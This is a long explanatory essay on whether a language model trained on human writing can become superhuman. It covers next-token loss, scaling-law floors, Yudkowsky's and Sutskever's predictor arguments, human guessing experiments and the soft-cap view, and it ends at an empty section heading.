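# Can a Model Trained on Human Writing Become Superhuman?

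## What it means for a model to absorb human text and to be superhuman

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each way the text could continue. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Much of what a model can do comes from pretraining, the first stage of its training, when its only task is to predict text, most of it written by people. Researchers disagree about how capable this task can make a model. Some think that predicting human writing well enough would already require more than human ability. Others think that a perfect predictor would write what humans write, including their mistakes, and that nothing in the task would push it to do better. Still others think that the way to surpass humans is for a model to learn from the results of its own actions, whatever it can or can't learn from text alone. They disagree partly because they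 often mean different things by "absorbing" human text and by "superhuman."

### Next-token prediction and its loss

Before training starts, a program splits the text into tokens, short strings of characters that are sometimes whole words but often only parts of words. Given the tokens up to some point, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 entries or more, a probability of coming next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and about 10 bits for one thousandth. The training procedure then shifts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The average penalty per token is the cross-entropy loss. Researchers who use natural logarithms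 report it in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Write p for the true probabilities of the next token, given everything before it, and q for the model's probabilities. The expected penalty is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y),

where the sum runs over every possible next token y. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) splits this into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the penalty that even a predictor with exactly the right probabilities incurs. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra penalty a model incurs when its probabilities are wrong. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p.

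Suppose half of all writers continue "She ordered a cup of" with "tea" and half with "coffee". The entropy is then 1 bit, which is the lowest expected penalty any predictor can achieve from those words alone. A model that gives each word a probability of 50% achieves it. A model that gives "tea" 90% and "coffee" 10% has an expected penalty of about 1.74 bits, 0.74 bits above the minimum. Perfect prediction in this sense means assigning the right probabilities, and a model that does so will still guess the wrong drink half the time.

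Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, average the same split over all contexts and use the standard names for the two parts, irreducible and reducible loss. Training can only remove the reducible part. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss alone doesn't show how large that part is, since a loss of 1.74 bits could come from a poor model of an easy sentence or a perfect model of a harder one.

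The distribution p is also slightly fictional. Almost any passage longer than a few dozen words has occurred only once, so nobody can count how often writers continued it one way or another. *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences* cautions that it isn't clear in advance that probabilities can describe a natural language at all. Most work on language models and nearly all arguments about a human ceiling rely on the assumption that they can.

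### How low the loss can go

Since nobody can observe p, researchers estimate the irreducible loss by extrapolation. They train models of many sizes, fit a curve to the losses, and read off the level at which the curve flattens. The best-known curve comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who in 2022 trained more than 400 models, the research that produced a model named Chinchilla. Their law is

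L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the irreducible loss. They put E at 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit on 240 data points that they reconstructed from a published graph, and found that the reported law described those points badly. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit put E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Both numbers are now history, and they describe one corpus and one way of cutting it into tokens.

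The newer estimate by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues uses web text from August 2026, recent enough to reduce the chance that the models had already trained on it. They fitted five families of public models with one shared floor and estimated it at 0.317 nats per byte (roughly, per character), with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The top of the range is the measured loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the best model they tested, because the floor can't be higher than a loss some model has already reached. That model has only about 5% of its loss left to remove if the central estimate is right, but 22% if the floor is at the bottom of the range. This uncertainty, which they call the most important limitation of their results, makes it hard to tell how close current models are to perfect prediction.

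A model can have a small remaining loss and still lack a lot of skill. Suppose one token in a thousand can be predicted only by doing a difficult calculation. If the model gives the correct token a one in eight chance, where a perfect predictor would be certain, this adds only 0.003 bits per token to its average loss.

The floor also depends on the amount of context. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English texts and took the results to suggest that the entropy per character levels off after about 100 characters of context. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated the exercise with four language models instead of people. On web text, the loss kept falling out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of leveling off. Poems were harder to predict, and their loss did seem to level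 off. A model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, but Scheibner and colleagues note that their curves are compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character approaches zero as the context grows without limit. That is hard to reconcile with the usual view, stated in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), that even a perfect language model must have a loss above zero. The data don't settle the question, because entropy estimates for natural language converge extremely slowly, according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), and the trend at measurable lengths may not hold in the limit. Any estimate of the floor therefore applies only to a particular kind of text and length of context.

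### Two readings of "fully absorbed"

A model could absorb a corpus by memorising it. Its loss on the training text would then approach zero, well below the irreducible loss, because a model that has stored the page on which the woman orders tea can reproduce the next word without estimating probabilities. Storing so much text would be remarkable, but it would not give the model any new skill.

In *FictionalQA* (2025), researchers repeatedly trained models on a set of invented documents mixed with ordinary web text. The models came to reproduce the endings of those documents word for word, but almost never did so for similar documents that the researchers had held back. Loss on the held-back texts fell at first and then rose. Language diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one, behave in much the same way. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), their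 losses on training text and new text fall together until the model starts copying, then diverge. The amount of training data matters a good deal. With a small training set, the diffusion models in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) restore corrupted training samples perfectly but fail on new ones, and the success rates on training and new samples converge as the set grows.

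The other reading of "fully absorbed" is that the model has matched the process that produced the text. This is tested on text the model has never seen, where a perfect match would give a KL of zero. The dispute over a human ceiling concerns only this reading. It is also the more relevant one for large models, though they do memorise some passages. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) finds that models store particular samples until they reach a capacity, after which general, reusable patterns replace the stored specifics. The paper extrapolates that most modern models train on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average document was in the training set.

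Well-calibrated probabilities are only weak evidence that a model has matched the process. A model that ignores the context and gives every word its overall frequency in the language has absorbed almost nothing, yet it is perfectly calibrated, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues observe.

### Superhuman at what, and compared with whom

Language models passed people at next-token prediction some time ago. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 60 people guessed each next token in random web passages. They were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 56% of the time, and a model with about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters still beat every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and ended up around the average. The comparison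 is a little unfair to humans, who don't think in tokens, and counting only tokens that were whole words shrank the gap considerably. A second experiment, which estimated the probabilities people would give and not just their first guesses, also favored the models.

At the time, these models were worse than people at answering questions and writing code, so a model can be superhuman at predicting text and still perform poorly at the tasks the text is about. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may predict better than people because they have more general knowledge, and that they could still plan badly. But the experiment does show that human predictions are far from the best possible, which matters for the later arguments. KL divergence is zero when a prediction matches the true distribution of the text, and even the best human guess has a divergence well above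 zero.

For tasks other than prediction, "superhuman" is used with four different comparisons. A model might do better work than the typical author of its training text. It might do better than the best author in each field, proving theorems better than the best number theorist and diagnosing patients better than the best cardiologist. It might do better than any one person across all fields combined. Or it might do better than humanity working together, with division of labour, laboratories and as many decades as a problem takes.

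Breadth is the easiest form of superhuman ability to grant. No single person wrote the corpus, and a model that matched an ordinary practitioner in every field would cover more ground than anyone alive. Even someone who firmly believes in a human ceiling can accept that. Beating the typical author at a particular task is less certain, and depends in part on temperature, the setting that controls how strongly the model favours the most likely token when generating text. The main disagreement is over whether a model can surpass the best author in each field, or humanity as a whole. These are very different standards, since a model slightly better than the leading specialist in every subject could still achieve less than ten thousand specialists with a particle accelerator.

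### What a corpus might limit

Human text could hold a model back through the facts it contains, the skill its authors showed, or the kinds of ideas they had. The limit on facts is that a model can't learn the depth of an unsurveyed lake by reading, unless something else in the text implies it. A collection of beginners' chess games might limit a model's skill, because it contains all the rules but few good plans. Everything Europeans wrote before 1600 includes many astronomical observations but no calculus, which is a gap in ideas. We can't infer much about one of these limits from evidence about another. For example, a model that plays better chess than the players it learned from might still be unable to invent something like calculus.

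Much human-written text also records things that nobody produced by skill. Ships' logs contain barometer readings, newspapers print share prices and football scores, and scientific papers report experimental results. A clerk can copy down barometer readings without knowing any meteorology, and the readings will still follow the behaviour of the atmosphere. A model that gets better at predicting them is fitting patterns in the weather, so the clerk's abilities set no obvious limit on how well it can do. The same is true of SMILES strings, which spell out a molecule's structure as a line of characters and were among the specialised material on which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested models. A chemist chooses which molecule to write down but can't choose how many bonds a carbon atom forms.

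So the claim that a model of human text can only be as good as the humans who wrote it applies most naturally to essays, proofs and chess moves, where the quality of the text is the quality of someone's work. Applying it to recorded measurements and outcomes requires a further argument.

### Base models, post-trained models and systems with tools

Pretraining produces a base model. It is trained to predict text, so the split into H(p) and KL describes its training objective exactly. Developers then add post-training, which includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training reinforces those that score well. After that, the target is no longer the distribution of human text, and an argument that holds for a perfect predictor may not apply. A finished product often also has tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code,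 and can use them to look up or compute facts that were never in the corpus. Interpreting a report that "a language model" has beaten the experts therefore first requires knowing whether it was a base model, a post-trained model, or a system with tools.

Even for a base model, prediction is only the training task. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, compares this to evolution. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing arithmetic is just doing arithmetic. The post cites work by researchers at the AI company Anthropic on how the Claude model predicts where a line of text will break. Inside the network, they found a geometric structure of helices that tracks position in the line, and nothing like a table of which token tends to follow which. The analogy is a fair reason not to infer that a model trained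 to predict can only parrot, but it doesn't establish how good the resulting abilities can get.

### Why forecasts depend on the answer

Forecasts of AI progress depend on what happens as the loss nears its floor. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes a floor of 1.7 nats and a curve on which each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss. It compares a leading developer, whose investment in computing grows about 3.6-fold a year, with someone who has a fixed budget of $1,000. The leader's advantage widens for some years and then shrinks, because both models are approaching the same fixed distribution of human text. If ability mostly tracks loss, as Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson speculate, cheap models eventually catch up and heavy spending brings little advantage. That forecast fails if better prediction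 keeps yielding new abilities right down to the floor, or if post-training moves models away from the distribution of human text. Gundlach et al. say they are unsure about models that learn by reinforcement or from synthetic data.

Running out of text is a different limit from a ceiling within the text, though forecasts often blur the two. In the Chinchilla law, a shortage of text appears as the term B/D^β, which stays above zero as long as the number of training tokens, D, is finite, however large the model. With the coefficients that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, one trillion tokens would leave about 0.085 nats per token of avoidable loss and ten trillion about 0.037, though these figures extrapolate well beyond the 500 billion tokens of the largest original runs. A developer short of text has a model that doesn't fully match human text, and could improve it by finding more text or getting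 more out of the text at hand. Neither would raise a ceiling within the text, which, if it exists, would apply even to a model that matched human writing perfectly.

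## The argument that predicting human text well takes more than human ability

People who reject the idea of a human ceiling usually start from the difference between writing a text and predicting it. A writer can put down almost anything, and the result is human writing. A predictor has to find the particular words this writer chose, which can take far more ability than the writing did. The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was answering the claim that a model trained to imitate human text can't get any smarter than the text. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models.)

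He argues mostly by example. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper means predicting how an experiment came out, and a news story may report something that nobody alive could have foreseen. People spend hours on paragraphs that a model has to predict with one pass through its layers per token. An observer who can predict which mistake someone will make must know that person very well, and could act the part of that person, mistakes included, without being equally prone to them.

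Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a related argument in two interviews in March 2023. "This text is actually a projection of the world," he told Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He argued that a network that compresses the statistics of text well enough learns some representation of the process that produced the text. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction might match human performance but not surpass it, Sutskever disagreed, though he granted that it looks that way on the surface. He said that people's behaviour comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a good enough predictor could deduce these and guess how a far more capable person would act, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree."

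Yudkowsky's argument is about how hard the task is, while Sutskever's is about what a network would have to learn to do it well.

### Multiplying and factoring

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list in which each row gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. A row might read 64,777, 211, 307. The person who wrote it picked two primes and multiplied them, which takes a minute with pencil and paper. The predictor gets the product first, so it has to factor that number to predict the primes.

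There are 143 three-digit primes. A predictor that assigns them equal probability incurs a penalty of log₂ 143, or about 7.2 bits, on the first factor. (A model may split the number into several tokens, but the penalties on the pieces add up to the same total.) A predictor that can factor can narrow the choice to 211 or 307. Its penalty is at most 1 bit, due to uncertainty about the order, and zero if the list always puts the smaller prime first. Once 211 has appeared, a predictor that can divide incurs no penalty on the second factor.

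The difficulty comes entirely from the order of the numbers. If each row gave the primes first, the predictor would only need to multiply, as the author did. Yudkowsky makes the same point with hash functions, which turn a text into a short string of characters through a calculation that is quick to do but extremely hard to reverse. A page that lists hashes, each followed by the original text, is easy to write and nearly impossible to predict. Ordinary writing often poses a milder form of this problem. A crime novelist, for example, may know who the murderer is before starting chapter one. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an AGI Friday newsletter post that argues against the human ceiling, gives the example of a doctor who might note a patient's symptoms on Monday and the result of a biopsy on Thursday. The doctor can copy the result from the laboratory's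 report, but a predictor has to make the diagnosis.

If the primes are 300 digits long, the author can still produce the rows easily, since an ordinary computer can find two such primes and multiply them in about a second. There are more than 10²⁹⁷ primes of that length, so a predictor that guesses evenly among them has a loss of about 987 bits, while one that could factor the product would have a loss of at most 1 bit. But no known method could factor such a product in a feasible time on existing computers, and much internet encryption relies on that. Making the model larger doesn't reduce the loss on these rows, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPT won't manage primes of any significant size.

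This also complicates the split between reducible and irreducible loss. The product determines the two factors, so the entropy of what follows it is at most 1 bit. The other 986 bits count as reducible, though in practice training couldn't remove them. Someone who estimated the irreducible loss by fitting a curve to the losses of real models would include those 986 bits in it. A task can therefore require far more than human ability to do perfectly, while every model that anyone could train falls well short of doing it perfectly.

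### Tycho Brahe's journal

Lists of factored numbers are rare and artificial. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares offer a more natural case in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a model trained only on texts from before the end of 1601. These texts don't mention the astronomer Tycho Brahe, and the model has to predict each entry in his journal. Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night. The planet usually drifts in one direction against the stars, but now and then it moves backwards for a while. Brahe never found the law behind this. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's records to work out that planets move in ellipses.

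Suppose Brahe wrote each position to the nearest minute of arc, a sixtieth of a degree. A predictor that can place Mars only somewhere within a two-degree stretch of sky has a loss of about 6.9 bits per entry, while one that can narrow it to a four-minute stretch has a loss of 2 bits. Training would strengthen whatever in the network produced the better predictions, even though Brahe did not know the law the positions follow.

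This example is better than the primes in one respect, because Kepler solved the problem by hand. But Kepler was human, so the example shows only that the task rewards a model for outdoing the author of the text, which is a lower standard than outdoing everyone. It also doesn't show that the better predictor would have found anything like Kepler's ellipses. A note on the If Anyone Builds It page acknowledges that models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

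### The argument in five premises

Neither Yudkowsky nor Sutskever sets the argument out formally. A version strong enough to conclude that a model trained on human text can become superhuman would need something like these premises:

1. Next-token prediction rewards every improvement in a model's probabilities, whether or not a person could have made the same prediction.
2. People are far from perfect at predicting what other people write.
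3. A better predictor could close some of that gap by means of abilities that no person has.
4. Training finds those abilities.
5. The model uses them when it answers questions, writes or solves problems, and not only when it assigns probabilities to someone else's text.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that the task isn't capped at human level. The first follows from the definition of the loss, which doesn't refer to what people can do. The third is true in principle, as the factoring example shows, but it isn't true of all text, since no ability would help a model predict a list of fair coin tosses.

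The second premise is a matter for experiment.

### People against models

People picked the right token about half as often as GPT-3 did in a guessing game run by Shlegeris and colleagues. The players, who earned $30 an hour, were members of a Facebook group and staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. They made 18,530 guesses in total. The website showed the correct token after each guess, so players could learn as they went.

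Counting correct first guesses ignores most of what the loss measures, so a second experiment estimated human perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 16 means a predictor is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the 54 participants compared two at a time. They read passages of up to 120 tokens and then saw the token that really came next alongside one generated by the language model GPT-2 small. They stated how likely each was to be the real one, choosing from 11 values between 1% and 99%.

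Write h(x) for the probability that a person gives to token x, and y for the true next token. Because the probabilities add up to 1,

h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x)/h(y)],

where the sum runs over every token x, including y. Each comparison supplies one of the ratios. The researchers collected 1,640 comparisons covering 120 next tokens and estimated the rest of each sum by sampling. To combine answers from different players, they had to assume that everyone shares the same probabilities, which their earlier write-up, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, calls dubious. By this measure, people did worse than every model in the comparison, including a two-layer network with 14 million parameters.

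The size of the gap is uncertain. Some players found the scoring hard to follow, and people are generally bad at stating calibrated probabilities, which would inflate their perplexity even if they had a good sense of the language. The estimator also has an error in the other direction, understating the loss by up to half a bit in tests on models. The earlier write-up also notes that the new estimate for people is worse than the perplexity of 7 to 60 per token implied by Shannon's letter-guessing experiment. Shannon's two subjects may have been more skilled or practised, and the text was different.

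Readers of that write-up raised a more basic objection. One pointed out that when people call the Go program AlphaGo superhuman, they are comparing it with players who trained for years and were the best of a large population. Nobody trains for next-token prediction, and the most persistent players in the study put in about five hours. Another reader argued that the brain predicts language constantly and unconsciously, and that a guessing game on a website makes little use of this ability. This reader thought the contest was as unfair as connecting GPT-3 to a robot body and making it play the same game by sight with no training. A third thought that this objection would rule out any comparison between people and machines, including AlphaGo's matches.

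Studies of reading avoid part of the problem, because readers predict upcoming words without being asked. People read predictable words faster, so reading times give some indication of what they expected. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, review work that compares these times with the probabilities models assign to words. In early studies, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. From about 2022 the relationship reversed, with newer models assigning high probabilities to words that still slow readers down. Oh and Linzen conclude that models now predict words much better than human readers do.

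Oh and Linzen attribute the difference to memory. An English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while the Llama 3 models trained on as many as 15 trillion. Asked to continue a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born, a model is likely to predict Tupelo, which many readers would not think of. Models also keep exact track of earlier words in a text, so they can easily predict a minor character's name that a reader forgot several chapters ago. They describe the evidence as preliminary and call for experiments that test readers' knowledge and memory directly.

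People are probably well short of the best possible predictions, so premise 2 seems well supported. The results give much less support to premise 3. A model can beat people on average loss by memorizing more names and better predicting which of two synonyms a journalist will pick. The small models that beat the players still wrote less coherent text than people do. Buck and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including differences in wording that no reader would care about. The case for premise 3 therefore has to rest on particular tokens, such as the position of Mars, where memory and a feel for style don't help.

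### Whether training gets that far

Such tokens are scarce. If the imagined corpus contained a trillion tokens and a thousand of Brahe's entries on Mars, learning to place the planet within four minutes of arc would save about 4,900 bits in total, or five billionths of a bit per token. This average somewhat understates the pressure to learn the skill, since the full penalty applies whenever the journal comes up in training. But the journal comes up rarely, and nearly everything else in the corpus pushes the parameters towards other skills.

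The natural reply is that a model can learn the same skill from many subjects, even if each supplies only a few examples. An ability that helps predict the position of Mars might also help with tide tables and sunspot counts, so training on all three would reinforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like this, suggesting that a model could pick up general patterns of reasoning from people and then carry them out faster and with fewer errors. The prediction argument doesn't establish how far real models share skills across subjects in this way, which is an empirical question.

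It also matters whether partial progress lowers a model's penalty. With three-digit primes it does. Suppose the list always puts the smaller factor first. A model that has learned only that the smaller factor can't exceed the square root of the product can narrow the first factor of 64,777 to 29 primes, which reduces its penalty from 7.2 bits to 4.9. Learning to rule out more candidates lowers the penalty further, so training can improve the model gradually. With 300-digit primes, the same rule typically saves only about 1 bit out of 987, and nobody knows of a series of small improvements that would lead from there to the answer. Problems that people haven't solved could be of either kind.

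*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* cites research from 2023 arguing that a model can learn some otherwise unlearnable complex tasks through next-token prediction when the training text spells out each intermediate step. Human text contains plenty of worked steps, but only for problems that some human could solve. This help therefore probably ends at about the point where a model would have to go beyond everyone who wrote the corpus.

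Rare examples are also a particular problem for systems that need many examples. Sutskever and Patel discussed why humans generalize better than models when they spoke again in November 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that training on human text could, in principle, produce models that surpass people. Whether current architectures, training methods and data are enough is, for them, a separate question. They judge that today's models are "not quite there yet," though a later note on their page adds that models have begun to do novel mathematics.

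### Kulveit's reply

Yudkowsky ended his essay with a bolder claim, that predicting text is mathematically harder than being a human. He added that it would therefore be surprising if GPTs did it by thinking the way humans do. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that training on human text doesn't cap a model at human ability, but rejected his comparison between predicting text and being a human.

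Kulveit argued that human brains also learn by prediction, but they predict sensory input. Doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. He gave the example of a friend who worked on the Large Hadron Collider data that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson, and whose brain needed a predictive model of enormous numbers of particle collisions to do that work. If the human task has no upper limit either, it makes little sense to call one task harder than the other. Yudkowsky's claim compares perfect text prediction with ordinary human performance. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that if it is fair to describe an AI as predicting the next token, it is fair to describe people as predicting the next sense datum.

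Kulveit thinks the differences that matter are in the data and the machinery. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an essay he cites, adapts Plato's image of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. People are in that cave, and a model trained on text is in a second one farther from the world, where it can only listen to them talk. Both have limited computing power and have to use it where it helps most. We can learn little about how a limited system will behave from what a perfect score would require. Kulveit noted that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and we learn almost nothing about those people from the fact that the task is impossible. He had the same complaint about a thought experiment in which someone makes up nonsense words and a mind familiar with that person's entire social media history gives the correct next word a 20% probability.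 Such a mind is so far from anything we could build that it is a poor guide to GPT.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant a narrower claim, that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. Kulveit agreed with that claim but still thought the original reasoning was invalid. In a later review posted under the essay, one reader accused Yudkowsky of retreating from a bold claim to a safe one. Another defended him by saying the essay was about which way training pushes a model that has reached human level, not where the model ends up. That seems the best reading of the essay, and under it the argument is sound through premise 3. It doesn't support premise 4, because a push in the right direction can be too weak or too rare to make much difference. The critical reviewer also thought the question had no practical importance by 2024, because developers no longer relied on human text alone.

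### Whether the ability would show

Even if training did produce abilities beyond the human level, a model might not use them in what it writes. This is little problem for text that records facts about the world. If a model can predict where Mars will be, the position it writes in the next line of the journal is the superhuman output. It is more of a problem for text that reflects its author's skill, because the most likely continuation is often a mistake.

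Kulveit doubted that a predictor must be better than the people whose mistakes it predicts. He argued that random slips are unpredictable for practical purposes, and that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run through the process that produces it. For example, if a pupil always forgets to carry and writes 47 + 38 = 75, a model can predict this answer by adding each column and dropping the carry, without computing the correct answer, 85.

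If the corpus instead contains many pupils, some of whom add correctly, a good predictor needs both the correct procedure and the one that forgets carries. It has to infer from the earlier sums on the page which one this pupil uses. Such a model can add correctly, but after a page of forgotten carries it will still put most of its probability on the wrong answer, 75.

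## The argument that a perfect predictor of human text writes like humans

People who believe in a human ceiling think a model that predicts human text perfectly will write what people would have written, whatever else it may be able to do. Their argument usually combines four claims, and someone can accept any one of them without the others. The first is that a model that fits human text perfectly will reproduce human errors as often as humans make them. The second is that a model asked for superhuman work will produce what people imagine such work to be. The third is that progress slows near the human frontier, because copying what people can already do is easier than discovering something new. The fourth is that a model will share the beliefs of the time its training text comes from.

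### Human errors at human rates

The claim about errors follows from the definition of the loss. A model with the lowest possible loss gives every mistake the probability that it has in human writing. Suppose 30% of writers give the same wrong answer to some question, and the preceding text doesn't indicate which writers they are. A model that puts 30% on the wrong answer has an expected penalty of 0.88 bits, the lowest possible. A more accurate model that puts only 1% on the wrong answer has an expected penalty of about 2 bits, so training would raise that probability towards 30%.

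Small mistakes also add up over a long piece of work. If people make a mistake in 2% of the steps of a calculation, a perfect predictor of their writing will, like them, complete a 20-step calculation without a mistake only about two times in three.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, said in the Big Technology Podcast episode *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025) that chatbots' answers conform to the statistics of the text they learned from. He also said that chatbots in their purest form can't invent anything new.

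The mathematics is right, but it describes a base model that draws its answers from its learned probabilities at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near 0, the model in the example would always choose the answer that 70% of writers give, which is the right one, though this setting would also make it consistently wrong on questions that most writers get wrong. Plain imitation provably never beats the best source on average, but developers can sample differently or train the model further.

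The "human rate" is also the error rate of finished text, which is much lower than that of people at work. A mathematician may throw away twenty failed attempts before publishing a proof, and the failures rarely reach the corpus. Proofs in good journals are nearly always correct. A model that matched the distribution of journal text perfectly would write correct proofs of newly published theorems at the first attempt, which no mathematician can do reliably. So even when sampled without changes, the model would outperform people working under the same conditions. However, its proofs would be no better than the published ones, and a perfect match to journals would not show whether it could prove theorems that nobody has proved.

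### Models that converge on the same text

Gundlach and colleagues use a version of the ceiling argument to forecast that cheap models will catch up with expensive ones. They argue that only a limited number of abilities help to predict human text, and that larger models pick up increasingly rare ones.

To show what a small difference in loss means, they calculate how much human text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. With a 5% risk of error, the expected number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss in nats, so a difference of 0.01 nats takes about 265 tokens and a difference of 0.001 nats takes about 2,650.

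The same formula roughly measures how far real models are from human text if the true distribution replaces the better model. In the central estimate by Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, the best model they tested was about 0.017 nats per byte above the floor. An ideal judge would then need only about 160 characters, a sentence or two, to tell that a passage came from people rather than that model. No actual judge knows the true probabilities, so a human reader would need far more text.

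The evidence is mixed on whether models' abilities converge as their losses do. Gundlach and colleagues modelled scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, as an S-shaped function of loss, and found that the gap between large and small models first widens and then closes. But the fitted curve levels off at 80%, because no model in their data scored higher, and they acknowledge that models may converge on a test only because the test is limited. On a harder version of the exam, models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens were catching up with the best, but when the researchers compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

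They also name cases where their argument may fail. They accept that AI systems can go far beyond imitating people with reinforcement learning or synthetic data. Models with nearly the same average loss may also differ greatly in ability, for example in arithmetic. In competitive games, a small advantage can decide most matches, and a stronger player can look for situations that its opponent doesn't know. Returns may diminish again, though, as both players approach perfect play.

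Even without these exceptions, models can converge on each other without converging on human ability. Two models that predicted Brahe's journal perfectly would be equally good at it, and both could predict the positions of Mars that Brahe had to observe.

### Asking for superhuman work

Suppose someone gives a base model the heading "A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by the greatest mathematician who ever lived" and lets it continue. The Riemann hypothesis is an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The people who write headings like this are mostly cranks and novelists, so the most likely continuation is a bad proof or a scene from a story. A better predictor would only write a more convincing bad proof. People who make this point in online debates conclude that such a model can only show us what humans think a superintelligence would say.

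This is an answer to Sutskever, who thought that a good enough predictor could work out how someone wiser than any real person would act. When Patel asked him where the insight would come from, he said from data on ordinary people. That might work for some abilities. A corpus contains calculations by beginners, competent people and experts, with fewer mistakes at each level. A model that had learned what changes between the levels might continue the trend and write like a mathematician who never makes mistakes. But the trend contains no clue to a theorem that nobody knew. Extrapolating in this way could therefore make a model more skilled than anyone while adding few new ideas.

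The loss determines the best probabilities only for contexts that occur in human text. If a prompt is out-of-distribution, meaning so unlike human writing that nobody would produce it, a model could fit human text perfectly and still continue the prompt in any way. Its output would depend on how the network generalises, which the loss doesn't determine. The claim about imagined superhuman work is therefore strongest for prompts that resemble things people write, like the heading above.

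Developers can also use post-training to get good work from a model. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses post-training on answers that experts write or on people's ratings of the model's outputs. The claim still partly holds for these methods, since the model learns what people take to be good work. It doesn't hold when a computer checks the work, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what anyone imagined a brilliant program would look like.

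### The soft cap

Some people in this debate accept that AI can pass human level but expect slow progress beyond it, which they call a soft cap. Copying a method is much easier than finding one, which is why plenty of twelve-year-olds can learn calculus even though it took mathematicians of the rank of Newton and Leibniz to invent it.

On this account, human text is so useful because people observed the world for thousands of years and wrote down what seemed worth keeping, and a model can learn from this record without repeating their work. Beyond the frontier of human knowledge, the model has nothing to copy and must observe and experiment for itself, learning much less from each observation than it did from each page. Supporters of the soft cap point out that developers go to great lengths to obtain human text, even though cameras and radio receivers could supply as much raw data as they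 wanted.

One reply is that a developer could run a thousand copies of a model only as good as a leading researcher. Science has always advanced past its frontier through the work of human-level researchers. Supporters of the soft cap agree that the copies could do this in principle, and some expect that they eventually will. But a thousand copies cost far more than one, they have to keep running for as long as anyone wants discoveries, and progress may be limited by a lack of data rather than thought, since even a thousand fast-thinking oncologists would have to wait five years for five-year survival figures.

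The soft cap seems most plausible where progress needs new measurements, and least plausible in mathematics, where a computer can often check a result immediately. The cap applies to both skills and ideas. Unlike the claim about copied errors, it doesn't depend on how anyone samples a base model, and it would also slow down a system trained by reinforcement learning.

A model that only copied human writing might also surpass the best individual human fairly easily, since it could combine things that no single person knows. Patel found it puzzling that this hadn't happened. According to the host of the Big Technology Podcast, who put the point to LeCun in March 2025, Patel complained that models had memorised the whole corpus without making a single connection that led to a discovery, whereas a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would have noticed, say, that two known facts pointed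 to a cure. LeCun replied that one should expect such discoveries from AI but not from large language models, which are good at retrieving existing solutions. The note about novel mathematics on Yudkowsky and Soares's page suggests that the complaint is out of date, though a new proof isn't necessarily the kind of connection Patel had in mind.

### The beliefs of the time

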